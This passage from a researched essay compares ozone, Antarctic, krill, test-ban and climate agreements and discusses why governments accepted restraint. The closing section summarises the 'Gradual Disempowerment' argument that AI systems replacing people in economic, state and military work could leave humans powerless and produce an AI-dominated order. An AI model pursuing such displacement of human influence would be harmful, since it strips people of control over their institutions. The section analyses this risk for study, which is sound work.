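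Refrigerators also need insulating foam, which manufacturers made with CFCs. If the foam takes another kilogram, and the replacement also costs $15 a kilogram instead of $1.50, that adds $13.50 per refrigerator. If the manufacturer spends $20 million on redesigning the compressor and sells five million refrigerators, that adds another $4 to each. The total increase is then about $20, or 4%. Buyers would hardly notice, but the tenfold difference in the price of the chemical mattered a great deal to DuPont, which sold it.

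The change was harder for people who already owned equipment that used CFCs, because new coolants did not always work in old machines. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a study from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, forecast that the phase-out would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over ten years. That is roughly $17 to $38 a year for each American.

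Some cost forecasts made around the time of the treaty were too high and others too low. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared them with the prices that CFCs later reached under the limits. Estimates from May 1986 were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main CFCs, and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Estimates from August 1988 seem to have been too low. So when governments signed in 1987, the published figures probably overstated the cost of limiting the main CFCs.

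### Solutions from the users

Many of the cheapest solutions came from companies that used CFCs and needed no new chemical from DuPont. Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based method that worked just as well. AT&T had probably begun the work before the treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had sued the EPA, had publicly named AT&T in 1987 as one of the largest American emitters.

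Other manufacturers found ways to avoid cleaning. Soldering leaves a residue of flux, which helps the metal bond, and the usual flux corroded the boards unless someone washed it off. Engineers at Ford in São Paulo had made a less corrosive flux from local plants, which helped inspire a "no-clean" process. With the EPA's support, AT&T and other companies formed an association to develop and share such methods. Maxwell and Briscoe found that these methods undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. One manager told them that his company had seen the restrictions coming and preferred "moving at our own pace".

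Car makers promised to use HFC-134a, one of the new chemicals, before regulators had approved it or anyone was producing it commercially, so chemical companies could build factories knowing they would have customers. Garages also began recovering and reusing the CFC-12 that had previously escaped when they repaired car air conditioners.

In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a struggling East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build a refrigerator cooled with propane and butane instead of CFCs or HFCs. The first models went on sale the following year. Propane and butane are flammable, but a household refrigerator needs very little of them. Larger German manufacturers had dismissed the idea but soon adopted it. Andersen and colleagues say that the treaty's refrigeration experts were sometimes biased against such coolants and underestimated how safe engineers could make them.

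According to the same account, only about 15% of the uses that had depended on ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to HFCs by 2017. For the rest, users had adopted different technology, prevented leaks or done without. Dugoua's 14 chemicals therefore cover only part of the change, and a count of patents on them leaves out much of what made it affordable.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The HFCs protected the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. This was known when companies adopted them. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs warm the climate, and by the 1990s some car executives were worried about HFC-134a. But the treaty's members had set out to save the ozone layer, and its limits did not account for the warming that a substitute might cause.

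Replacing CFCs still helped the climate a great deal, because many of them are even stronger greenhouse gases. In 2007 a team led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders, and including Andersen, estimated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction target of the Kyoto Protocol's first period. The treaty's members responded that year by speeding up the phase-out of HCFCs. A second paper in 2009 estimated how much the climate would gain from limits on HFCs, whose use was growing.

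In 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs too. The Kigali Amendment came into force in 2019 and requires cuts of 80–85% in stages, with later deadlines for developing countries. HFCs hardly affect ozone, so the case for controlling them under an ozone treaty rests almost entirely on their effect on the climate. Members could reuse the Montreal Protocol's expert panels and its fund for poorer countries, and many of the same companies were ready to sell the next replacements.

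Those replacements include hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down much faster in the air and cause far less warming. Some HFOs turn into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. Andersen and colleagues recommend alternatives that avoid fluorocarbons.

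## Who watches the ozone layer now

The members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. But CFCs are easy to make with old, well-known chemistry, and a government may not know about every small factory on its territory. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the air for these gases long after most of the public has stopped thinking about them.

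The expert panels that Mostafa Tolba organised in 1988 (there are now three) still advise the treaty's members, who control nearly 100 substances. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the atmosphere about every four years. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people and other living things. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates how much gas factories leak, which chemicals industry can replace and how much money poorer countries need. None of the panels can give a government orders, but they can put a problem on its agenda. The heads of the science panel bring new issues to the members' annual meetings, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

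### Two ways to count emissions

Governments report every year how much of each controlled chemical their countries produced, imported and exported. Engineers then estimate how much of it will escape and when, since the gas in a foam panel may take decades to leak out.

The other method is to measure the gas in clean air at remote places such as the west coast of Ireland, Tasmania and the South Pole, and work out how much people must have released to produce those readings, so it does not depend on what governments report. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 55,000 tonnes. If it later falls by only 30,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to about 70,000 tonnes, even though the air contains less of the gas than before.

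The answer depends on how quickly the gas breaks down. If sunlight destroyed 1.8% of it a year instead of 2%, the first estimate would be 45,000 tonnes rather than 55,000. Scientists also cannot tell from remote stations where a gas came from. To find the source, they need instruments close enough to catch bursts of polluted air, and a model of the winds to trace each burst back.

### The return of CFC-11

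CFC-11 was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and its concentration in the air had been falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

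Montzka's team considered less alarming explanations. Old foam might have been releasing more gas, or the circulation of the upper atmosphere might have changed. They thought a change in circulation could account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it, most likely in East Asia.

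Reporters and campaigners found some of the users within weeks. In June 2018 the *New York Times* published interviews with people in the foam business in Shandong province, China, who said factories there preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and promised to punish offenders, but the illegal production it found was much too small to explain the emissions.

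In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the excess to eastern China. They used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sometimes receive air from that region. Eastern China's emissions had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Rigby's team found no significant increase in the other areas that stations could observe, but much of the world lay outside those areas.

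Emissions then fell quickly. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions were about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly their level before the rise, and that eastern China accounted for much of the drop. The scientists thought the world had probably avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

The dates suggest that exposure in 2018 mattered more than the tracing study of 2019, because emissions were already falling when that study appeared. Credit for the 2018 exposure is harder to divide. Without air samples from remote stations, nobody would have known to look for illegal CFC-11, but it took reporters and campaigners to identify companies using the gas and find out why. Chinese officials also had to act, and some producers may have stopped simply because they feared being caught. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the slowdown in CFC-11's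 decline and the first public warning, and the tracing depended on two stations that happened to be in the right place.

### The leaks that the treaty allows

The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-destroying chemicals used as feedstocks, which are chemicals used up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that very little of them will reach the air. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, published in April 2026, Reimann, Western and colleagues found that this assumption was badly wrong. The 14 scientists who wrote the paper include Montzka, Rigby and Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole in 1986. They are an epistemic community that is still studying the ozone layer decades after the original alarm.

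The exemption was reasonable when governments adopted it. In 1990 they urged one another to keep feedstock leaks low and asked the technology panel for an estimate. The panel reported in 1994 that well-designed and well-run factories lost about 0.5% of what they produced. It also expected total leakage to shrink by 2000. One of the main feedstocks was carbon tetrachloride, used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which manufacturers were about to stop producing.

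Both assumptions failed. The 0.5% described good factories, but Reimann and colleagues estimate typical losses at 3.6%: 2.5% during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% when factories turn the feedstock into something else. For carbon tetrachloride they use 4.3%. Use of these feedstocks also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. A group of factories that used 1,000 tonnes in 2000 and leaked 0.5% would have lost 5 tonnes. If its use grew at the average rate and it leaked 3.6%, it would have used 2,630 tonnes in 2024 and lost about 95.

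Some of the growth comes from efforts to protect the atmosphere, because manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, the replacements for HFCs. Other feedstocks are used to make plastics, including one used in electric car batteries.

Air samples exposed this error too. The last permitted uses that released carbon tetrachloride ended in 2010, but measurements still showed emissions of tens of thousands of tonnes a year afterwards. A 0.5% leak could not explain them, even after scientists added emissions from old landfills and accidental production in PVC factories, so they raised the estimated leakage. For most other feedstocks, they compared measured emissions with reported production and estimated losses of 2–4%. The technology panel later added up the losses at each stage and got 3.6%, so two fairly independent methods agree.

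Reimann and colleagues projected emissions under three assumptions to estimate the effect of the leaks. The table gives emissions as the amount of CFC-11 that would do the same damage. The last column shows when stratospheric chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level, a common benchmark for recovery.

| Leakage from 2024 | Emissions in 2050 (thousand tonnes) | Return to 1980 level |
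|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2065 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| Current rates | 63 | 2073 |

At the leakage rate that governments originally expected, the exemption would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about one year. At current rates, it would add about seven more years, with a range of 6 to 11. That estimate assumes that use of most feedstocks stops growing after 2034. If growth continued at the recent pace until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. It could also be shorter, for example if governments restrict HFOs because some of them form a persistent acid. The leaks also warm the climate. In 2050, leakage at the current rate instead of 0.5% would add the equivalent of about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024.

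Reducing leaks is probably much easier than giving up the products, because some factories already kept leaks to 0.5% in the 1990s. But while the treaty sets no limit on leaks, the owner of a leaking factory has little reason to spend money on reducing them.

### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas more than 10,000 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, over a century. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, an old refrigerant that is also a feedstock for non-stick plastics. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to report HFC-23 emissions and to destroy the gas as far as practicable. Factories can destroy it, but doing so costs money and produces nothing to sell.

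Measurements of the air put global HFC-23 emissions in 2023 at about 14,200 tonnes. Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026) report in *Expanding the Watch*, a World Meteorological Organization article, that known sources and countries' claimed destruction would imply only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. The unexplained part, between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes, warms the climate about as much as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some factories may destroy less HFC-23 than they report, but a gap in global totals cannot show which ones.

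Governments have been slow to pursue the matter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes the differences between measured and reported HFC emissions as one of the more contentious issues at that year's meeting of the treaty's members. At their next meeting, in Kigali in November 2026, the members asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share emissions data based on air measurements. Sharing is voluntary, so a country that wants to hide its emissions can decline.

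### A large hole in a recovering layer

The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, NOAA (2026) announced in November. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026).

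The weather caused this, since the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere cannot have changed enough in one year to explain it. Ozone loss depends on clouds that form only in extreme cold, and a ring of winds called the polar vortex keeps the cold air over Antarctica. Large atmospheric waves usually rise from below and disturb the vortex. In August and September 2026 they were weak, so the vortex stayed unusually wide and the cold area was larger.

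The long-term trend is better. The level of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. The hole has also been forming later in the season in recent years, which he takes as a sign of healing. The size of the hole in a single year, whether large or small as in 2025, is therefore weak evidence about recovery.

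WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the science panel's 2022 assessment. If countries keep their present policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2040 date is much earlier than the 2073 in Reimann's projection because Reimann's tracks chlorine and bromine rather than ozone. Rising carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction there, so ozone can recover before all the chlorine has gone.

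The science panel has finished the executive summary of its next assessment, which hundreds of scientists have written or reviewed, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The report also examines a possible new threat to ozone, spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the earth.

### Less money in Kigali

The hardest negotiations in Kigali were about the Multilateral Fund, which has helped developing countries comply with the treaty since the early 1990s. They ran into the early hours of the last day and produced a package of $695 million for 2027–29. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years.

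The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. The package equals 41% to 57% of that estimate. Many delegates thought the package too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), although the Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate. EIA reports that American delegates had already said repeatedly, a year earlier, that the previous package was too high and that the fund was unlikely to commit much more than half of it. The large carry-over gives that argument some support, but late projects can also leave money unspent even when it is needed.

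Members also saved money on their own institutions by shortening one of the 2027 meetings, cutting back some of the experts' in-person meetings and telling the technology panel's foam committee to report only every two years unless members need more. These savings may be sensible, but they mean less regular reporting on foam, the product in which the illegal CFC-11 was used.

### The instruments

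After the CFC-11 case, the science panel warned that there were too few regional stations to find the source of unexpected emissions. Members began to study the gaps in 2021, then mapped possible sites and estimated costs. In 2024 they asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for a few trial projects. In Kigali they agreed that the stations mattered, particularly in the Global South, but adopted no decision because they disagreed about how to run them. EcoPortal says that possible host countries were worried about legal liability and control of their data. Their caution is understandable, since data from a station might be evidence against factories in the host country or a neighbouring one.

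The older network, which measures ozone itself, is getting smaller. It began during the International Geophysical Year and includes more than 50 Dobson spectrophotometers like the one at Halley Bay, 85 of the newer Brewer spectrophotometers, and about 50 sites that send up balloons. The Dobsons and Brewers are in 55 countries. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the network of ground stations was shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

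Satellites cannot fully replace these stations, because scientists use ground readings to check satellite measurements for drift. The ground instruments need checking too, every two years for a Brewer and every five for a Dobson. Ozone recovers so slowly that readings must stay accurate to within 1–3% for decades, or scientists could mistake an instrument's error for a trend. Dulguerov and colleagues report that the checks often depend on voluntary funds, that many instruments are ageing, and that Japan's calibration centre, which served Asia and the south-west Pacific, has closed.

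Measurements of ozone-destroying gases also depend heavily on a few governments. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing NOAA's research laboratories, which run one of the two main global networks that monitor these gases, but Congress continued to fund the laboratories.

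## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Four of the five cases ended in agreements that held. In the fifth, over krill, governments have kept an overall catch limit but failed to agree on much else.

| Case | What scientists established | Public alarm | Cost of restraint | Strategic gain to the strongest parties | How others can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Rivals could do research side by side; no finding of harm to the continent | Low, apart from fear of Soviet bases in Australia and of fallout in Argentina | Very low: nobody had firm plans for weapons there | Large: each superpower kept the other's weapons out | Observers may visit any station at any time | Peaceful use and a nuclear ban, both still in force |
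| Mining ban, 1991 | Little about mining, since there was none to study | Moderate, and strongest in Australia and France | Close to zero: there were no mines | Small | The same observers | A ban with no end date |
| Krill, 1982–2026 | The size of the stock and the risk of concentrated catches; no proof of damage | Low until recently | High for the Norwegian and Chinese fleets | None | Catch reports | An overall limit, but no Peninsula reserve and no rule to spread the catch |
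| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout reaches milk and bones; no agreement about the harm from small doses | Very high | Low: tests could go underground | Moderate: hopes of isolating China and slowing the spread of the bomb | Debris drifts across borders | An end to American, Soviet and British tests in the air, but not underground |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs can destroy ozone; no agreed cause of the ozone hole at the signing | High over American spray cans in the 1970s, moderate by 1987 | Low for sprays; higher for refrigeration, but falling after the treaty | Large: American companies' foreign rivals had to cut too | Governments' reports and air samples | A phase-out of nearly all the chemicals |

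Restraint required little sacrifice in all four successes, either from the start or soon after. But if krill companies restrained themselves, they would catch less and, unlike DuPont with CFCs, would have no substitute to sell.

Even when restraint was cheap, however, somebody still had to give companies and governments a reason to act. European companies could have switched their sprays to propane in the 1970s, but they went on using CFCs. Well-run factories kept feedstock leaks low in the 1990s, yet typical losses today are much higher.

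Mass alarm was neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty. The Antarctic Treaty was agreed in 1959 without it, and the Soviet Union and the United States resumed nuclear testing in 1961 despite years of protest. Alarm may have had more influence on which harm governments dealt with. People feared fallout, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 removed it but let the weapons programmes continue.

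Scientists took part in every case, including the failure, so their presence cannot explain why some efforts succeeded. But they were indispensable in the ozone case, because nobody can see or smell a thinning ozone layer.

Strategic gain explains the results almost as well as cost does, except for the mining ban. The ability to check compliance explains less, because members can count krill catches fairly well and still disagree about them. Checking did affect what the test ban covered. The Soviet government refused to let foreign inspectors look for underground tests at home, though it had accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where it presumably had less to hide.

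### Persuading one powerful party

Advocates often succeeded by changing what one powerful party wanted, and that party then pressed the others. The political scientist Peter Haas, who interviewed more than 35 people for *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), concluded that the ozone experts had their greatest effect through the United States and DuPont, whose actions changed the choices open to other governments and companies. A campaign group's lawsuit brought American regulators back to the subject. The prospect of American rules worried DuPont, which then wanted its foreign rivals to face limits too.

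Congress added to the pressure. At a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether his bills on CFCs had helped in the negotiations, and Benedick said they had. It would have been hard for Benedick to tell a senator otherwise, but foreign governments plausibly took the threat of American legislation seriously.

Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont and the environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They argue that such coalitions are often possible because a new rule usually suits some companies in an industry better than others. Campaigners can look for the companies that stand to gain instead of trying to win over the whole industry.

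The voting rules determined how many parties advocates had to persuade. Opponents of Antarctic mining needed only one claimant state to refuse to ratify, and two major ones did. Campaigners for a krill reserve have to satisfy every member of the commission, so China could block the reserve even if campaigners won over Norway.

### Four explanations

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a group of experts who share values, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want adopted, as well as a diagnosis. Haas argues that officials facing a complicated, unfamiliar problem turn to such experts to find out where their country's interests lie. If the experts also obtain posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can last. If Haas is right, governments should act sooner where these experts have access to them, and different countries should arrive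 at similar policies.

The ozone case fits this well, but partly by definition. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If they count as members, the community's influence on American policy is unsurprising.

Of the five cases, the test ban probably fits Haas's explanation least well. Governments asked experts from both blocs how to detect underground explosions. The experts' agreement broke down, and the treaty became possible only when governments left underground tests out of it. Haas does not claim that experts are always necessary, and he accepts that power limits what they can achieve. In the same collection of studies, G. John Ikenberry found that agreement among economists had shaped the settlement after the Second World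 War only in areas away from political conflict. If that is generally true, experts will tend to prevail where little is at stake and governments give up little by restraining themselves.

*Ozone discourses* (Litfin, 1994) puts more weight on "knowledge brokers", the people who select scientific findings and present them to decision makers. According to a review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct* (India Environment Portal, 1995), Litfin saw the contest between rival interpretations as the critical factor in the Montreal negotiations. On this view, the same findings can support different policies, and the result depends on whose interpretation wins.

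The ozone debate left plenty of room for interpretation. Grundmann recounts in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that the atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone told Congress a computer model might be wrong by a factor of two. Industry could take this to mean that the problem was half as bad as predicted, but it could just as easily be twice as bad. Grundmann also contrasts the "thinning" of the ozone layer, which suggests worn cloth, with a "hole", which suggests a burst balloon.

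The 1959 Antarctic Treaty is the hardest case to explain with Litfin's argument. The parties had hardly any scientific findings about damage to Antarctica to argue over, and they agreed mainly because they distrusted one another.

Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* gives a larger role to official scientific assessments and to institutions that can adjust rules as governments learn more. An assessment by many experts is harder for opponents to dismiss than a single new paper. If Parson is right, treaties with regular assessments of this kind should become stricter over time, as the Montreal Protocol did.

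The krill case weakens this explanation. The commission has had a Scientific Committee since the 1980s, yet in 2024 its members lost the rule that spread out the catch. Parson's supporters could answer that the two bodies are different. Mostafa Tolba chose the original ozone experts for their knowledge, whereas every member government has a seat on the krill committee. The ozone treaty's members can also tighten its limits by vote. This reply is fair, but it means that good assessments work only when the voting rules allow members to act on them.

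Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* argues that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives, and that most treaties don't change behaviour much. Barrett would expect deep cuts to last only where a country would lose more by leaving or cheating than by complying. India's decision to join the Montreal Protocol supports him. India had planned to expand its production of CFCs, but according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering to help pay for the change. Barrett notes that the threat of trade restrictions was enough, so members never had to impose them.

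The mining ban is more difficult to explain with Barrett's theory. Between 1988 and 1991 nobody opened a mine, found a valuable deposit or threatened a trade penalty, so the material gains and losses stayed much the same. Yet the governments that had agreed to permit mining now agreed to ban it. The campaign had changed how much some of them cared about the harm, or at least how much they feared voters who cared about it. An explanation that treats governments' preferences as fixed cannot account for this change.

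Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that many scholars treat companies too much as followers of government rules. Companies had a central role in the ozone case because they controlled the technology that a solution depended on. This helps explain why DuPont's change of position mattered so much, but it explains little about the Antarctic Treaty, where governments were the main parties.

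The four main explanations partly answer different questions. Haas and Litfin mostly ask how governments come to want restraint. Barrett asks whether they will keep their promises, and Parson asks how a modest promise can grow into a larger one. The ozone treaty needed governments to want restraint, keep their promises and expand them, which may be why each scholar can find so much support in it.

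### The limits of five cases

Four of the five cases are in this comparison because they succeeded, which can easily mislead. In an invented example, governments face 100 shared harms and would give up little by restraining themselves on 40 of them. They act on four of those 40 and on none of the other 60. Someone who studied only the four successes would find that restraint required a small sacrifice every time, and might conclude that a small sacrifice leads to agreement. But governments failed to act on 36 of the 40 harms where the sacrifice was small.

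Successful cases can still show that a condition was unnecessary, since one treaty reached without mass alarm is enough to show that governments can agree without it. Learning whether a condition makes success likely requires failures too, and the krill case is only one failure.

The five cases are not independent either. The mining ban and the krill rules both grew out of the Antarctic Treaty, and many of the same governments negotiated all three. Fear of fallout influenced both the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Because there are so few separate events and at least as many possible causes, several explanations will fit equally well.

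The causes also affected one another. Public alarm about spray cans led to the American ban, which left DuPont with a poor CFC business and made it more willing to give CFCs up. Because the public influenced DuPont, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the Montreal Protocol was due to each.

Governments' acceptance of restraint also doesn't prove that it was a small sacrifice. Barrett writes that it is "really only in hindsight" that protecting the ozone layer seems easy. Estimates from before an agreement are a better guide, though they don't always settle the matter. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, did not consider the test ban a small sacrifice until they had assurances about underground testing.

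People who took part may not be reliable judges of what mattered. Diplomats and companies both explained the Montreal Protocol in ways that flattered themselves. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that diplomats credited a new environmental awareness, while companies said they had simply followed the science.

### The climate talks as a check

Climate change is a useful comparison because scientific agreement is strong and many people are worried, but restraint has been expensive. Experts began pressing for political action on it about a decade later than on ozone. In 1985, 89 participants from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and confirmed that the world was warming, according to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*. Tolba was involved here too, and proposed a panel to advise governments. In 1988, participants at a conference in Toronto called for the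 world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32%. Barrett adds that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target individually, and none did.

A lack of public concern does not seem to explain the difference. Writing in Dialogue Earth in 2012, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that Americans were no more worried about ozone in the late 1980s than about climate change in the decade up to 2012. The comparison is rough because the polls used different questions, but it gives no reason to think the public demanded much more action on ozone.

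Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to how the United States saw its own costs and benefits. Prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, suggested that the country would lose by complying, even if every other party complied. Sunstein argues that officials believed the treaty was a bad deal. He does not endorse the studies' figures, and notes that some economists thought they understated the damage from warming.

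Haas doubted that his explanation would work for climate, because the United States resisted action and because action was costly and the cost fell unequally on countries. He also thought that governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for the United Nations, partly to regain control over scientists who had pushed the issue up the agenda too fast. Member governments elect the chair, so they can keep out someone they consider too independent.

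The climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ended in another failure. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in the final hours the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the main political text, the "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* confirms that disagreement over fossil fuels prevented a consensus, and that the conference ended on 22 November, two days late. Countries did agree on 36 other items, including climate finance and adaptation.

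Observers disagree about who was to blame for the collapse at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group blocked any language on fossil fuels and that a majority refused to accept a text without it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out, and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weaknesses. In both accounts, the conference needed a consensus. As with krill, the harmful activity continues while members disagree.

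Around 80 countries signed up, outside the formal talks, to a global target for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035, so the pact's failure is not a direct measure of what countries are doing about emissions. Their agreement, like the early reductions in CFCs, was about switching to a substitute.

The climate case shows that scientific agreement and public concern are not enough. Cost may not be the only obstacle, because climate differs from ozone in other ways. Barrett points out that ozone loss harms every country, while gradual warming would benefit some. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the replacements, whereas a coal company cannot so easily switch to selling solar panels.

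### How advocates could make others listen

Most of the advocates could not stop a mine, a bomb test or a chemical factory on their own authority. They influenced people who could, through votes, purchases, courts, a free press and expertise that governments needed.

Votes helped most when a government was worried about an election, as Australia's was when it rejected the minerals convention. But Pielke cites Paul Burstein's study of 36 American policies, which found that Congress acted in line with public support on only half of them. Public opinion had much more influence when it opposed a change than when it favoured one. This may have helped the opponents of Antarctic mining, who wanted to stop something new.

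Before the federal ban, consumers influenced companies by refusing to buy spray cans. But a boycott works only against those who sell to the public, so nobody could use one against nuclear testing.

Courts gave a small group power even when most people had lost interest, as in the 1984 suit against the Environmental Protection Agency. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise credits a legal petition with compelling the agency to plan for protecting the ozone layer before the science was certain. Alan Miller, the lawyer who drafted the petition, also advised on the paper, so it may overstate his influence. Whatever his influence, the campaigners relied on a law that required the agency to act, while the German lawyers who sued on behalf of dead seals had no such law and lost.

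A free press let people find out what governments would have preferred to keep quiet, such as the contamination of the *Lucky Dragon* and the draft rules for Antarctic mining. It also gave scientists an audience. James Lovelock, who was the first to measure CFCs in the air and initially opposed regulating them, told Grundmann that the public and politicians would probably never have taken the problem seriously without F. Sherwood Rowland. He said Rowland had "barnstormed" the country and gone to every little town. Lovelock disliked this way of doing science but thought Rowland had probably been right.

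Expertise gave scientists access that other campaigners lacked, because officials needed answers they could not work out for themselves. But its value depended on trust, which scientists risked losing if they campaigned, since critics could accuse them of betraying scientific ideals. Grundmann argues that Rowland and his allies had earned enough credibility during the long argument over CFCs to make good use of the ozone hole when it appeared. Government and company scientists could also reach people whom protesters could not, as Mac McFarland did at DuPont.

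The Marshall Islanders were among the people most harmed by nuclear testing, yet they had almost none of these means. They could not vote in American elections, the American weapons programme did not depend on anything they bought, and their petition to the United Nations did not stop the tests.

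## Whether advocates would keep their power if AI systems ran the economy and the state

The American government could ignore the Marshall Islanders because it did not need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people everywhere could eventually be left with little influence as AI replaces them in the work that institutions depend on, even if no machine ever tries to seize power. This gradual disempowerment could end in an AI-dominated order, in which AI systems do most economic, administrative and military work and make most of the decisions in it.

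### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without planning to, because institutions that need people to run have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

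In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Earlier machines took over some tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI may be able to do nearly every task. A company that had a person check every decision would then lose customers to faster rivals, so even managers who wanted to keep their staff might replace them with AI.

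States have depended on people for taxes, administration and military service. A government whose soldiers come from its own population cannot treat that population too badly, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both limits. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and pass on most of what circulates, harmful ideas could last longer.

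The paper uses rentier states as evidence. These states live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Lucan Way argued in a 2026 seminar that economic dependence on the state weakens opposition parties, civil society and independent business (Stanford CDDRL, *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, 2026). But oil does not always have this effect. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that it has not transformed politics in Guyana as the theory predicts. They blame the threats to democracy there on winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and on politicians with little commitment to democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The comparison therefore gives reason to worry about states that live on AI revenue, but it is a weak basis for predicting what they will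 do.

### How the losses reinforce one another

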